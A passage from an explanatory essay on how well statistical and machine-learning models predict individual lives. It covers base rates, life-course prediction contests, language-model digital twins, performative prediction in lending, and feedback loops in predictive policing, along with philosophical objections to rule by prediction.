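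Withholding data gives some protection. A person who has never used the platform, for example, leaves no likes for the model to score. But few people can avoid leaving records with their bank, employer and tax office. The estimate may also be wrong, but Mühlhoff doesn't think this excuses the people who make it, because a false guess about someone's health can harm them as much as a true one.

### Why most of the people flagged would not have offended

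Suppose that 500 of the city's 100,000 residents will commit an offence. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the city's records are perfect.) The city's model flags 80% of the future offenders and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It therefore flags 400 of the 500 future offenders and 9,950 of the other 99,500 residents. Of the 10,350 people flagged, 400, or about 4%, would have offended.

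In general, the share of flagged people who would offend is:

(catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

The share of flagged people who will actually offend depends mainly on the base rate, which is the share of all residents who will offend, here 0.5%. If 20,000 of the residents were going to offend, the same model would flag 16,000 people correctly and 8,000 wrongly, so two-thirds of the list would be correct. With only 500 offenders, the city would have to cut its false-flag rate from 10% to about 0.4% for half the people on the list to be future offenders. The model's overall accuracy of about 90% is misleading, because the city could classify 99.5% of residents correctly by never flagging anyone.

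People on the list are still nearly eight times as likely to offend as the average resident. The list may therefore be useful for deciding whom to offer job training, even though 96% of the people on it will not offend. But if the city used it to detain people, it would lock up about 25 who would not have offended for every one who would.

A fair assessment of a model also depends on what officials would do without it. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model could cut the number of people held before trial by 40% with no increase in crime. Judges also make predictions, and theirs may be less accurate than a model's. This is the best argument for using imperfect predictions, but it applies only where the institution would make a forecast anyway, so it doesn't justify starting to forecast who will offend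 among people no court has dealt with.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The invented model correctly identifies 80% of offenders. Whether real models do as well depends on the outcome being predicted, and the best-known test of how predictable lives are had discouraging results. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth around the year 2000. Participants in the Fragile Families Challenge received the data up to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades. Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of forecasting research, 160 teams took part.

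The organisers scored the entries using R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everybody. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average. With nearly 13,000 pieces of information per family, the best model for grades scored 0.19, so its typical error was only about 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average. Scores for the other outcomes were low too. The best entries did only modestly better than a regression with four variables that an expert had picked.

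Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises when the model gets the average outcome wrong for people with identical records, and researchers can reduce it with better methods or more training cases. Irreducible error arises because people with identical records still turn out differently, and no method can reduce it without different data or a different task.

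The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for Charles, a boy at an online school, but he reported 1.75. That term he had moved his schoolwork from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games until his mother found out and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, was doing well until her father died. The researchers could not have measured the move or the death, because both happened after data collection stopped, when the children were nine. In other cases the survey had missed something that already existed, such as a helpful circle of friends and relatives, or had recorded it too crudely. But the interviews didn't reveal a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

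"Irreducible" here means irreducible for a given set of data and a given time span. An institution that collected data constantly would have learned of Bella's father's death, but only after it happened. It could then forecast her grades for the next term, as teachers do. Such constant updating resembles what Deleuze called control. It probably makes forecasts more accurate, but partly by forecasting less far ahead.

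### Bigger data and newer methods

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. To find out, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tried to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. They compared each chosen model with a regression that used a single variable, and the median gain was 0.01.

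Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But these outcomes tend to persist or follow a known course, so predicting them hardly requires machine learning. The researchers could predict height at fifteen about as well as the winning model did using only the child's sex and height relative to other nine-year-olds. Outcomes that concerned only a parent were also more predictable (median R² of 0.11) than those that concerned only the teenager (0.02).

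Credit scores may still be useful despite these results. Lenders and social services often predict outcomes weeks or months ahead rather than six years, and many have records on far more people. Cantrell and colleagues acknowledge these differences and add that they used off-the-shelf methods, which don't include the newest ones.

A Dutch contest, which Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report, met most of these objections. Its 147 participants tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some worked with government registers covering almost 6 million people, and others with a survey of 1,382 people whose outcomes were known. The organisers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its picks that are right. (The invented city's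 model would score 0.07.)

The best model using the Dutch registers scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of those it predicted would have one did. A simple model using age, sex, education, partner and existing children scored 0.19, so detailed records helped a great deal. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) also reports that life histories predict who will move house better than basic demographic facts alone.

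Newer methods didn't close the gap. *LifeSentence* (2026) recounts how the developers of life2vec, probably the most famous system of this kind, trained it on the registers of six million Danes. They treated each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words, and showed that these sequences carry information about who will die. One team adapted life2vec and tested it on Dutch births, where it scored 0.57. A large language model that another team had trained on life histories written out as text got the same score. An older method based on decision trees narrowly beat both.

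The survey model scored 0.76, higher than the register model, although fewer than 1,000 people with known outcomes were available to train it. The two scores aren't directly comparable because births were more common in the survey group, but the survey model also scored higher when the organisers tested both models on the same people. Much of its success came from a question about whether and when people intended to have a child. A model that used only the answer scored 0.64, and most of the contest's survey models failed to beat it.

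This fits poorly with the idea that a government using algorithms can know people better than they know themselves. Rouvroy describes algorithmic government as never asking people for their intentions. For births, at least, a government that never asked would lose the best evidence it could get. Asking works less well where people have reason to lie, as they do when planning a fraud.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from biological chance. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and luck in conception, miscarriage and contraception determined who had a child. Even a model with complete information about everything except luck would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Real models score well below that, so better data could still help. But the simulation leaves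 out luck in love, work and health, which no doubt lowers the highest possible score further.

Health may prove a more promising field, since diseases often develop over years. Cantrell and colleagues list a model of disease histories, published by Shmatko and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, among several new methods not yet widely used to predict outcomes for individuals. They also cite a 2026 study of individual longevity among older Americans, by Badolato and colleagues, among those that typically find low predictability. The two results are compatible, because a model could be good at estimating how common an illness will be among people with similar histories without being able to predict how long one of them will live.

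### Language models that imitate particular people

Since 2024, researchers have also tried to predict people by giving a language model a long record of what someone has said and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. Such a model is called a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that early twins, which Park and colleagues built from interviews, scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll. A score of 1 would mean that the twin matched a person's answers as well as the person did when asked again. Twins built from both interviews and survey answers scored 0.86, but even those given only demographic facts scored 0.74. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that another set, built from more than 500 answers per person, reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of people's own consistency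 when asked again.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested that second set against simple baselines in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The twins scored 0.748 for how closely their answers matched the people's own. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. The hundreds of other answers given to the twins therefore added almost nothing to the score.

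The twins were slightly better at telling people apart than twins that had only demographic facts. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answer and the person's real answer averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic twins. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, which is close to the typical result for the American teenagers.

Peng and colleagues explain that other studies report higher correlations because of how they compare people with their twins. Park's team compared each person's answers with the twin's across many questions. Most people agree with the same statements and reject the same others, so a twin that always gives the popular answer will match almost anyone fairly well. Such a twin can't predict which people will disagree with the majority, and that prediction is the more important test for a theory about the loss of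 difference.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could work out people's personalities from their writing, reaches a similar conclusion. Many models had a low average error because their predictions stayed near the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, within limits. It dates from 2023, and far stronger models have appeared since, so these scores shouldn't be treated as final. But anyone who claims in future that a machine can imitate a particular person should have to show that it beats the same baselines.

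The table collects the main results. The scales differ, so each score should be compared only with the baseline beside it.

| Test | People | Outcome | Best score | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile Families Challenge (2020) | Over 4,000 families | School grades at 15 | R² 0.19 | Four-variable regression, modestly worse |
| Cantrell and colleagues | 2,121 families | 484 outcomes at 15 | Median R² 0.03 | One-variable regression, typically 0.01 worse |
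| Sivak and colleagues, registers | Almost 6 million | Birth within three years | F1 0.59 | Demographic facts, 0.19 |
| Sivak and colleagues, survey | 1,382 | Birth within three years | F1 0.76 | Demographic facts, 0.25; stated intention, 0.64 |
| Park and colleagues' twins | Over 1,000 | General Social Survey answers | 0.86 of self-consistency | Demographic facts, 0.74 |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 | 164 attitudes and choices | Accuracy 0.748; correlation 0.20 | Demographic facts, 0.746; correlation 0.145 |

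### Regularities without laws

In *Machine Demons*, the sociologist Pardo-Guerra (2026) thinks that enthusiasts for machine learning have confused two old ambitions. The mathematician Laplace imagined a being that could calculate the whole future because it knew the position of every particle and the forces acting on it. Auguste Comte wanted a "social physics" that would describe regular relations between social facts without looking for hidden causes. According to Pardo-Guerra, machine learning produces something like Comte's social physics, but people describe it in Laplace's terms. For example, users of a model that predicts imprisonment from neighbourhood data talk as though the pattern behind its predictions were a force that causes imprisonment.

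He compares these patterns to the work of Adolphe Quételet, a Belgian statistician who noticed in the 1830s that the numbers of crimes and suicides barely changed from year to year. Quételet could have forecast the number of crimes in the next year fairly well without knowing who would commit them. Daniel's score has the same limitation, because predicting what a group will do is different from predicting what one person will do.

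Pardo-Guerra gives three reasons why more data won't turn patterns into laws. Social categories change as people use them, unlike the mass of an object, which stays the same when someone measures it. Data also depend on the circumstances in which people made them, so a model trained to recognise "professional fit" learns the judgement of whoever labelled the examples. Finally, software processes signs, which become knowledge only when a community interprets them.

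The newest results support Pardo-Guerra's modest expectations. He allows that life2vec may be an exception to the general lack of progress in prediction, but an adapted version predicted Dutch births less accurately than decision trees did. But his reasons don't explain these results very well, because having a child is about as clear and stable a category as social science has, and births were still hard to predict. Sivak and colleagues attribute much of the error to chance and missing information, which fits better. Pardo-Guerra's point about shifting categories probably matters more for vague targets such as employability.

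A lender needs the patterns that matter to persist only roughly, and it can retrain its model when they drift. The stronger claim in *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025), that projections from social data yield true predictions only if the future is exactly like the past, is therefore too strict. But Rehak is right that drift is a problem. Cantrell and colleagues note that they trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years. A working system has to predict for people who come later, so it may do worse.

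These arguments are mainly about what social scientists can know. An institution can act on people without knowing any scientific laws of society. A lender doesn't need to know why people with a certain spending pattern default more often, as long as they keep doing so. It can make money from a million customers using weak regularities, even though these reveal little about any one customer.

### Does the theory need accuracy?

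As the example of the woman without life insurance showed, Rouvroy's argument doesn't depend on whether predictions are valid. She also denies that data mining rests on a belief that human behaviour follows fixed laws. In her view, profiling is attractive because people now seem too complicated to understand, and it spares officials the work of interpreting them. If so, the low accuracy scores don't refute her argument, and may even help to explain the demand for profiling.

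She adds that profiling systems are hard to prove wrong because of what she calls "backward performativity". If a customer does something their profile didn't suggest, the system records it and adjusts the profile, so the failed prediction becomes training data instead of counting against the method. This fairly describes systems that update constantly and that nobody audits. But the Dutch organisers kept some outcomes hidden until the models had made their predictions, so wrong predictions were counted as errors. Institutions could test their own systems in the same way.

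Rouvroy's argument still depends partly on accuracy, because she also claims that people lose the possibility of disobeying. The invented city's model misses 100 of the 500 offenders, who remain free to offend. The city could catch more of them by lowering the model's threshold, but it would then flag thousands more people who would never have offended. An inaccurate system can exclude many people, but it can be sure of stopping every offender only by flagging everyone, which doesn't require a model.

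Matsumi and Solove's objection depends less on how accurate predictions are. They object that institutions decide people's futures for them, and refusing someone a loan does that whether or not the forecast is accurate. Inaccurate forecasts strengthen their objection because more people lose opportunities for no good reason.

Leslie is in the most difficult position, because the "consummately calculable" people he fears seem to require emotion-reading software that he thinks can't work. The way out that his word "tempered" offered him also has a broader form: institutions need not fit the model to the people if they can fit the people to the model. A model learns what past employees or borrowers were like. Institutions reward those who resemble them and turn away the rest. Some people adapt, and others find that fewer choices are open to them. Behaviour then becomes more regular, and a model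 that was poor at first comes to look accurate. (How far predictions really change what they predict is a separate question, for the next section.)

This could happen without anyone understanding the person being predicted. A call-centre worker who must read from a script is highly predictable, and her manager can know what she will say next without any insight into her character. The argument is coherent and removes the contradiction in Leslie, but it supports a smaller claim than his. The script makes her predictable at work, which doesn't show that her opinions, friendships or weekends are predictable too. Leslie fears the management of each person's "inner life", and that would require fitting people much more deeply than a script does.

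His claim can at least be tested in this form, because it implies that people should grow easier to predict as institutions rely more on prediction. Sivak and colleagues suggest repeating their contest with later groups of Dutch residents to see whether births become more or less predictable. Loan repayment would probably be a better test than births, since lenders and employers have little interest in making people's families follow a model. If Leslie is right, a fixed method should predict repayment more accurately as scoring spread, even among people whom lenders accepted without looking at their scores.

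## What happens when a prediction is acted on?

The weaker version of Leslie's claim requires predictions to change the outcomes they predict. Matsumi and Solove think predictions often do. In *The Prediction Society*, they identify four problems: fossilisation, unfalsifiability, pre-emptive intervention and self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Four problems

Fossilisation means that forecasts carry the past into the future. Suppose a company has hardly ever promoted anyone who took several years off to raise children or nurse a parent. A model trained on its personnel files will give such people low scores. Managers who follow the scores will pass them over, and next year's files will contain a few more cases of the same pattern. In her review of the draft for Jotwell, Hildebrandt describes the problem as "scaling the past while freezing the future". Prejudiced managers could pass the same people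 over without a computer, but the scaling is newer. A vendor can sell one model to a thousand companies, so a woman whom one employer turns down can't count on the next to judge her differently. Retraining the model on how such people perform after promotion might help, but the company would first have to promote some of them.

A prediction is unfalsifiable when, as with the loan applicant, there is no fact to check it against. If a council gives a 14-year-old boy a 30% chance of offending before he turns 18, he can't disprove it at 14. Hildebrandt traces part of the difficulty to probability, and that part remains even when the boy turns 18, because a 30% risk is compatible with both a clean record and a conviction. The council's method is easier to test. If it gave 1,000 boys a 30% risk and only 100 offended, the method was wrong. But this test works only if the council does not intervene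 with the boys.

People usually make forecasts in order to act on them, but intervening pre-emptively makes it impossible to check whether the forecast was right. A judge who refuses bail because of a high risk score will never learn whether the defendant would have offended while awaiting trial. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) note in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that outcomes for reoffending scores exist only for prisoners who are released. Hildebrandt connects the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. The comparison is loose, because Goodhart's law usually describes people adapting to a measure, as when borrowers open accounts they don't need because a lender rewards having several, and the detained defendant hasn't adapted to the score.

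A self-fulfilling prophecy comes true because people act on it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* takes as its main example a 1968 study by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, who reported that teachers' expectations affected how well their pupils did. Software could now supply the expectation. If it rates a girl as likely to fail mathematics, and her school moves her to a class that covers half the syllabus, she may well fail the examination. Hildebrandt extends the sociologists' saying that situations people define as real are real in their consequences to situations that machines define. In the school example, though, the software's rating has this effect only if the school believes it.

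Because of such cases, Hildebrandt sees no firm line between prophecy and calculated prediction. She doesn't consider them equally good, though, because she wants forecasters to face mathematical and empirical tests. The council could check its 1,000 forecasts if it were willing to wait, but an oracle can be too vague to be proved wrong.

She also praises Matsumi and Solove for looking beyond harm. A cost-benefit analysis includes what the girl loses by failing mathematics, but it has no obvious way to include the fact that the school decided for her, which would still be true if she ended up happier in the easier class.

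### A lender that makes its forecast come true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem mathematically. A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts, because people or institutions act on it. In one of the paper's examples, a bank charges a customer more interest because it predicts she may default. The higher payments are harder to keep up, so her risk of default rises.

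Ordinary machine learning assumes that the population stays the same whichever model the engineers choose. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model, using the following symbols:

- θ stands for the model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts.
- Z is a single case. It consists of X, what the bank knows about a customer, and Y, what she does (1 if she defaults, 0 if she repays).
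- D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results when the bank uses the model with settings θ.
- ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, a measure of how far the model's prediction is from the outcome in case Z. A common choice is the square of the gap.
- E means the average over all cases.

A model's performative risk, PR, is its average loss on the population that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

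A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller loss on that population. If θₛ stands for the stable settings, and "argmin" for the value of θ that makes an expression as small as possible, then:

θₛ = argmin E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

A bank that retrained a stable model on fresh data would always get the same model back.

For a simple example, suppose that a lender's customers all look alike on paper, so the model predicts the same risk of default, p, for each of them. At the lender's lowest interest rate, 10% would default. The lender charges more when it predicts a higher risk, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real one:

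true risk = 0.10 + 0.5 × p

The lender first predicts a default risk of 0.10, using records from when it charged everyone the lowest rate. It sets its interest rates to match that risk, and 15% of its customers default. It retrains the model on the new records, predicts 0.15 and raises its rates, and 17.5% default. In the next two rounds 18.75% and 19.4% default, and the prediction and the default rate eventually settle at 0.20, because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would then find nothing wrong, although half of the risk comes from acting on the prediction.

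If the lender had started with a far too pessimistic prediction of 0.60, retraining would have lowered it to 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and eventually back to 0.20. So retraining can remove a baseless prejudice, provided the lender keeps lending to everyone and sees who repays. But it magnifies real differences. Customers with a 5% risk at the lowest rate would end up at 10%, and customers with a 15% risk would end up at 30%, so the gap between them would double. The lender's model would then appear better at telling who will repay from who won't.

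Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and if a small change in the model changes the population only slightly. In the example, the 0.5 measures how strongly the population reacts, so the gap between predicted risk and 0.20 halves in each round. If the reaction strength were 1 or more, predicted risk would keep rising until everyone defaulted.

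A stable model may not have the lowest possible performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues call the model whose settings θ minimise that risk, PR(θ), "performatively optimal". In the example, the lender would minimise its average squared error by predicting that nobody will default. The prediction would be wrong for the 10% who still default, but the error would be 0.10, compared with 0.16 at the stable point, because customers are easier to predict when fewer of them default.

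This is good for these customers, but minimising error in the same way can push others towards default. If true risk were 0.60 + 0.3 × p, the lender would have the smallest error if it predicted certain default, which would raise the real risk to 0.90. Lenders have no obvious reason to do this on purpose, because they want profits rather than small errors. But engineers who choose models purely for their accuracy in use will tend to favour those that make people more predictable. This is a more plausible route to the society that Leslie fears than emotion-reading software is.

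How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the effect. The 0.5 is invented, and Perdomo and colleagues didn't measure a real effect either. They tested their method on a real data set but simulated people's reactions to the predictions.

The lender's records would not reveal the effect. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the actual outcomes, so passing an accuracy test doesn't show that a forecast is harmless. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework has no case in which nobody uses the model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. The 10% default rate in the example may therefore be the wrong comparison. A lender without a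 model would still have to charge every borrower enough to cover its losses, which would push some of them into default too.

### When acting on a forecast hides the answer

The lender's forecast produced evidence that supported it. But when an institution prevents what it predicted, its forecast looks wrong, and no one can tell from the records whether it was.

Suppose a school's model gives each of 100 pupils a 60% chance of dropping out. The school finds them all tutors, and only 20 drop out. Perhaps the model was right and the tutors kept 40 pupils in school. Or perhaps only 20 were ever going to leave, and the tutors made no difference. The school's records would be the same in both cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is if nobody intervenes. These pupils all had tutors, so the school can't observe how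 many would have dropped out without them.

Retraining can make things worse. A model trained on the new records will estimate that such pupils have only a 20% risk of dropping out, and the school may decide that they don't need tutors. If tutoring had been preventing dropouts, 60 of the next 100 pupils will leave, the model's estimate will rise, and the school will bring the tutors back. Retraining never settles in this case because a small change in the score, from just below the school's threshold to just above it, has a large effect on the children. The school would eventually learn that tutoring works, but only by taking it away from children who needed it.

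*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu et al., 2025) criticises the habit of treating prediction as an isolated task and calls for an approach centred on intervention. On that view, the school should ask whether the scores and the tutors together lead more pupils to stay on. It could find out by allocating tutors by lottery whenever it had too few. The result wouldn't show whether the forecast about any single pupil had been right.

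### Patrols and police records

Unlike the lender's forecast, which caused real defaults, a crime forecast can increase the number of recorded crimes without anyone committing more of them, because police record what they see and they see most where they patrol.

*To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, tested this idea on Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac needed a measure of crime that didn't come from the police, so they chose drug use, which a national health survey measures. They combined the survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. The estimated drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two poor and largely non-white areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as other places.

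Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Police following its forecasts would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white ones, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. To simulate feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and included the extra crimes in the next day's data. The algorithm's forecasts for those places rose further and further above its forecasts elsewhere.

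The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a feedback loop could work but not that Oakland had one. The Markup (2021) noted that the study didn't use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol told Mic that it leaves out drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum and Isaac replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop doesn't depend on their estimates of drug use. Even if police began with records that represented crime perfectly, the extra crime they discovered in the targeted areas would soon distort those records.

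Ensign and colleagues proved a more extreme result with a simple model. An officer decides which of two areas to visit by drawing a ball from an urn, with one colour for each area. She puts the ball back, and if she finds a crime she adds another of the same colour. Suppose she finds crime on 10% of her visits to the first area and 11% of her visits to the second. In the long run, she will spend all her time in the second. If the areas have equal crime rates, the eventual split depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour the urn started with, so she never learns that the two are alike. The lender that started at 0.60 recovered from its mistake because it could see whether everyone repaid, whereas the officer learns nothing about the area she doesn't visit.

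Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with Lum and Isaac's figures. Based on estimated drug use, the area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols, and the area with the second most should have received the rest. In the simulation, the police eventually sent every patrol to the first area.

Police also hear about crimes from residents, including those in areas that officers rarely visit. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. Their formula implies that reports can weaken it a great deal. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if residents report crime accurately and their reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the second area gets about 54% of the patrols, compared with its fair share of 52%. But when they simulated PredPol itself, the loop seemed to persist even with many reports. They proposed discounting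 the crimes that officers discover in an area in proportion to how often they patrol it, which worked in both simulations. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, analysts would discard 90% of the incidents that officers discover there.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe how Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, where victims in some districts are much less likely to go to the police. Models that used only victims' reports overlooked those districts, so reports are not a neutral check on patrols. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that the choice of algorithm can create a feedback loop even when the data are unbiased. Semsar and colleagues are not convinced, because the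 simulated police in that study could cover only the ten highest-ranked regions, and a shortage of officers might have caused the hotspots.

Semsar and colleagues also compared PredPol with an older method, hot spots policing, which sends officers where recent crimes are most concentrated. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any, and ran each setting 20 times. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol was more accurate on average in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had a smaller gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in their average share of police. But its distribution of officers among neighbourhoods grew more unequal in all eight, usually faster than under hot spots policing.

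The direction of the bias also varied with the crimes included. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol increasingly sent officers to Black neighbourhoods. When the simulation included every type of crime, it increasingly sent them to White neighbourhoods in most settings. A feedback loop magnifies whatever pattern is in the records, which may differ from the one Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

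The Baltimore study treats recorded crime as all crime, and assumes that people in every neighbourhood are equally likely to report it. It also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a forecast may reduce incidents in the area it singles out, and the next forecast will send officers elsewhere. Simulations can't settle which effect is stronger in a real city.

PredPol's founders ran a field experiment in Los Angeles, comparing days when the software chose where to send patrols with days when human analysts did. They found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two. The result is useful evidence about replacing analysts with software, but it doesn't show that the analysts were fair. Semsar and colleagues add that the experiment didn't examine where patrols would concentrate after years of feedback.

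### Are there facts about the future?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a broader case against prediction in her book *Prophecy* (2026). She argues that statements about the future are never facts, because the future doesn't exist yet and "there are no facts about what doesn't exist". In a podcast interview, McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026), she draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them, as when an official marries a couple by pronouncing them married. Véliz thinks many predictions are implicit commands. Someone who says it will rain tomorrow is telling the listener to take an umbrella, and a financial agency that forecasts trouble for a country can cause it by scaring off investors.

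Martin Cohen is sceptical of Véliz's book in his review for The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). He objects that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow and that the sun will rise in the east, barring upheavals in the solar system. He also thinks that Véliz slights the social sciences, which make claims about the past and present as well as the future. Her advice to take less interest in worldly power irritates him too, since people trying to stop a war have to care about both power and the future. Other reviewers were kinder, including one in the *Financial Times*, quoted by BookBrowse, who called the book "ingenious, scathing and often profound".

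Cohen's sum is a poor counterexample, because arithmetic isn't about tomorrow in particular. The sunrise is a better one. Véliz could answer that the prediction that the sun will rise is only an extremely safe guess. Their disagreement would then be a very old one, about whether a statement can be true before anything has happened to make it true. Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni (2024), in *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?*, recall Aristotle's example of a sea battle. He held that there must either be a battle tomorrow or not be one, but that neither outcome is necessary today.

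The argument against rule by prediction doesn't depend on whether there are facts about the future. If there are none, there are none about tomorrow's rain either, yet Véliz checks her weather app every day and objects mainly to predictions about people. The important difference, she told McBrien and colleagues, is that predictions about people affect those people, whereas forecasts don't affect the weather. This is a claim about cause and effect, and Cohen could accept it while still holding that there are facts about the future, such as tomorrow's sunrise. If a lender's interest rate caused a borrower to default, she has the same complaint against the lender even if it was already true last year that she would default.

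Véliz also says that jailing someone is a very effective way to predict where he will be tomorrow. She thinks that when powerful people get better at predicting human behaviour, it is usually because they are creating it. That fits the lender with the stable model but is too sweeping as a general rule. The models in the Dutch contest predicted births moderately well, and nobody had used the forecasts to influence who had children, so their success can only have come from patterns that already existed.

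### Can a predicted future stay open?

Esposito and colleagues are less hostile to forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. They trace the idea of an open future to the late eighteenth century. Before then, they argue, people thought the future was hidden from them but didn't see it as theirs to shape. Afterwards, people came to see it as the result of decisions made in the present under uncertainty, so they asked whether to risk starting the sea battle rather than whether it would happen.

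Probability theory helped people make such decisions, but Esposito and colleagues think it has always had three weaknesses. It gives averages when people want to know about their own case, its results can be hard to interpret, and a forecast may alter what it forecasts. They argue that algorithmic prediction turns all three into resources. Their example is precision medicine, in which doctors use genetic sequencing and other biological markers to choose treatments for particular patients. Doctors call a finding "actionable" if it lets them intervene in the future it predicts. Suppose a marker indicates that a woman's tumour will spread unless she takes a certain drug. She takes it and the tumour doesn't spread, which is the result everyone wanted.

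The claim about individual cases is doubtful, because a genetic marker only narrows the group a patient belongs to. Esposito and colleagues also hope that forecasters can intervene and then learn from the results, but this raises the same difficulty that the school had with its tutors. Medicine can often overcome it with randomised trials that compare treated and untreated patients, but a court can hardly jail defendants at random to find out which of them would have offended.

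If an open future means an undetermined one, prediction leaves most futures open, since even at the lender's stable point four out of five borrowers repay. Matsumi and Solove care more about who gets to decide. The woman with the tumour can accept or refuse the drug after hearing the forecast, a choice she wouldn't have had without the test. The borrower can pay the higher rate or go without the loan. The defendant who was refused bail has no choice about the forecast, and he can't prove it wrong because he will still be in jail on the day it would have been tested.

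## What happens to people who do not fit the pattern?

A judge who refuses bail because of a forecast may be detaining someone the forecast is wrong about. Critics of prediction make three complaints that they often don't separate: institutions judge a person by the records of others who resemble him, misjudge unusual people, and treat being unusual as a threat in itself. A person can have grounds for one of these complaints without the others. If the defendant would have offended, the judge hasn't misjudged him, but she has still used other people's records to decide his case. Airport staff who search a passenger because his route is odd are treating the oddness as a threat, though they may have formed no opinion of him.

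### Judged by the records of others

In *Differences That Make a Difference*, the philosopher Hinsch imagines an employer who hesitates to promote women because more women than men of a certain age give up promising careers for family reasons. This seems unfair to a well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving, because the statistic, even if correct, describes other people.

Kohl quotes the term "deindividualisation of the person" for this complaint, but rejects the complaint in its general form. She relies on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argues that all judgement involves generalising. Travellers choose an airline by its safety record, and employers prefer applicants with good grades from a prestigious university. Some applicants with poor grades would do the job better, but an employer who judged everyone from scratch would probably make more mistakes, because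 wide discretion leaves more room for inconsistency. Schauer also sees a kind of fairness in ignoring differences between people, and thinks this is one reason Justice is shown wearing a blindfold.

Kohl adds that using only a person's own record would not avoid the problem. A bank that judges a man by payments he missed ten years ago is also generalising from his past to his present. The bank also needs other people's records to interpret his, because it can't tell whether three missed payments is a lot without knowing how many other people miss.

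This shows that nobody can judge people without generalising, but a more modest complaint remains. In *Treating People as Individuals*, the legal scholar Eidelson (2013) argues that the duty to do so is compatible with generalising from statistics. The duty requires respect for a morally important property of people, which he explains using philosophical work on autonomy. On a view like this, Hinsch's employer could consult the statistics about women but would wrong the candidate by ignoring her own choices and actions, such as turning down easier posts for ten years. It is hard to say how much weight her choices should have, and the statistics may still be the better guide.

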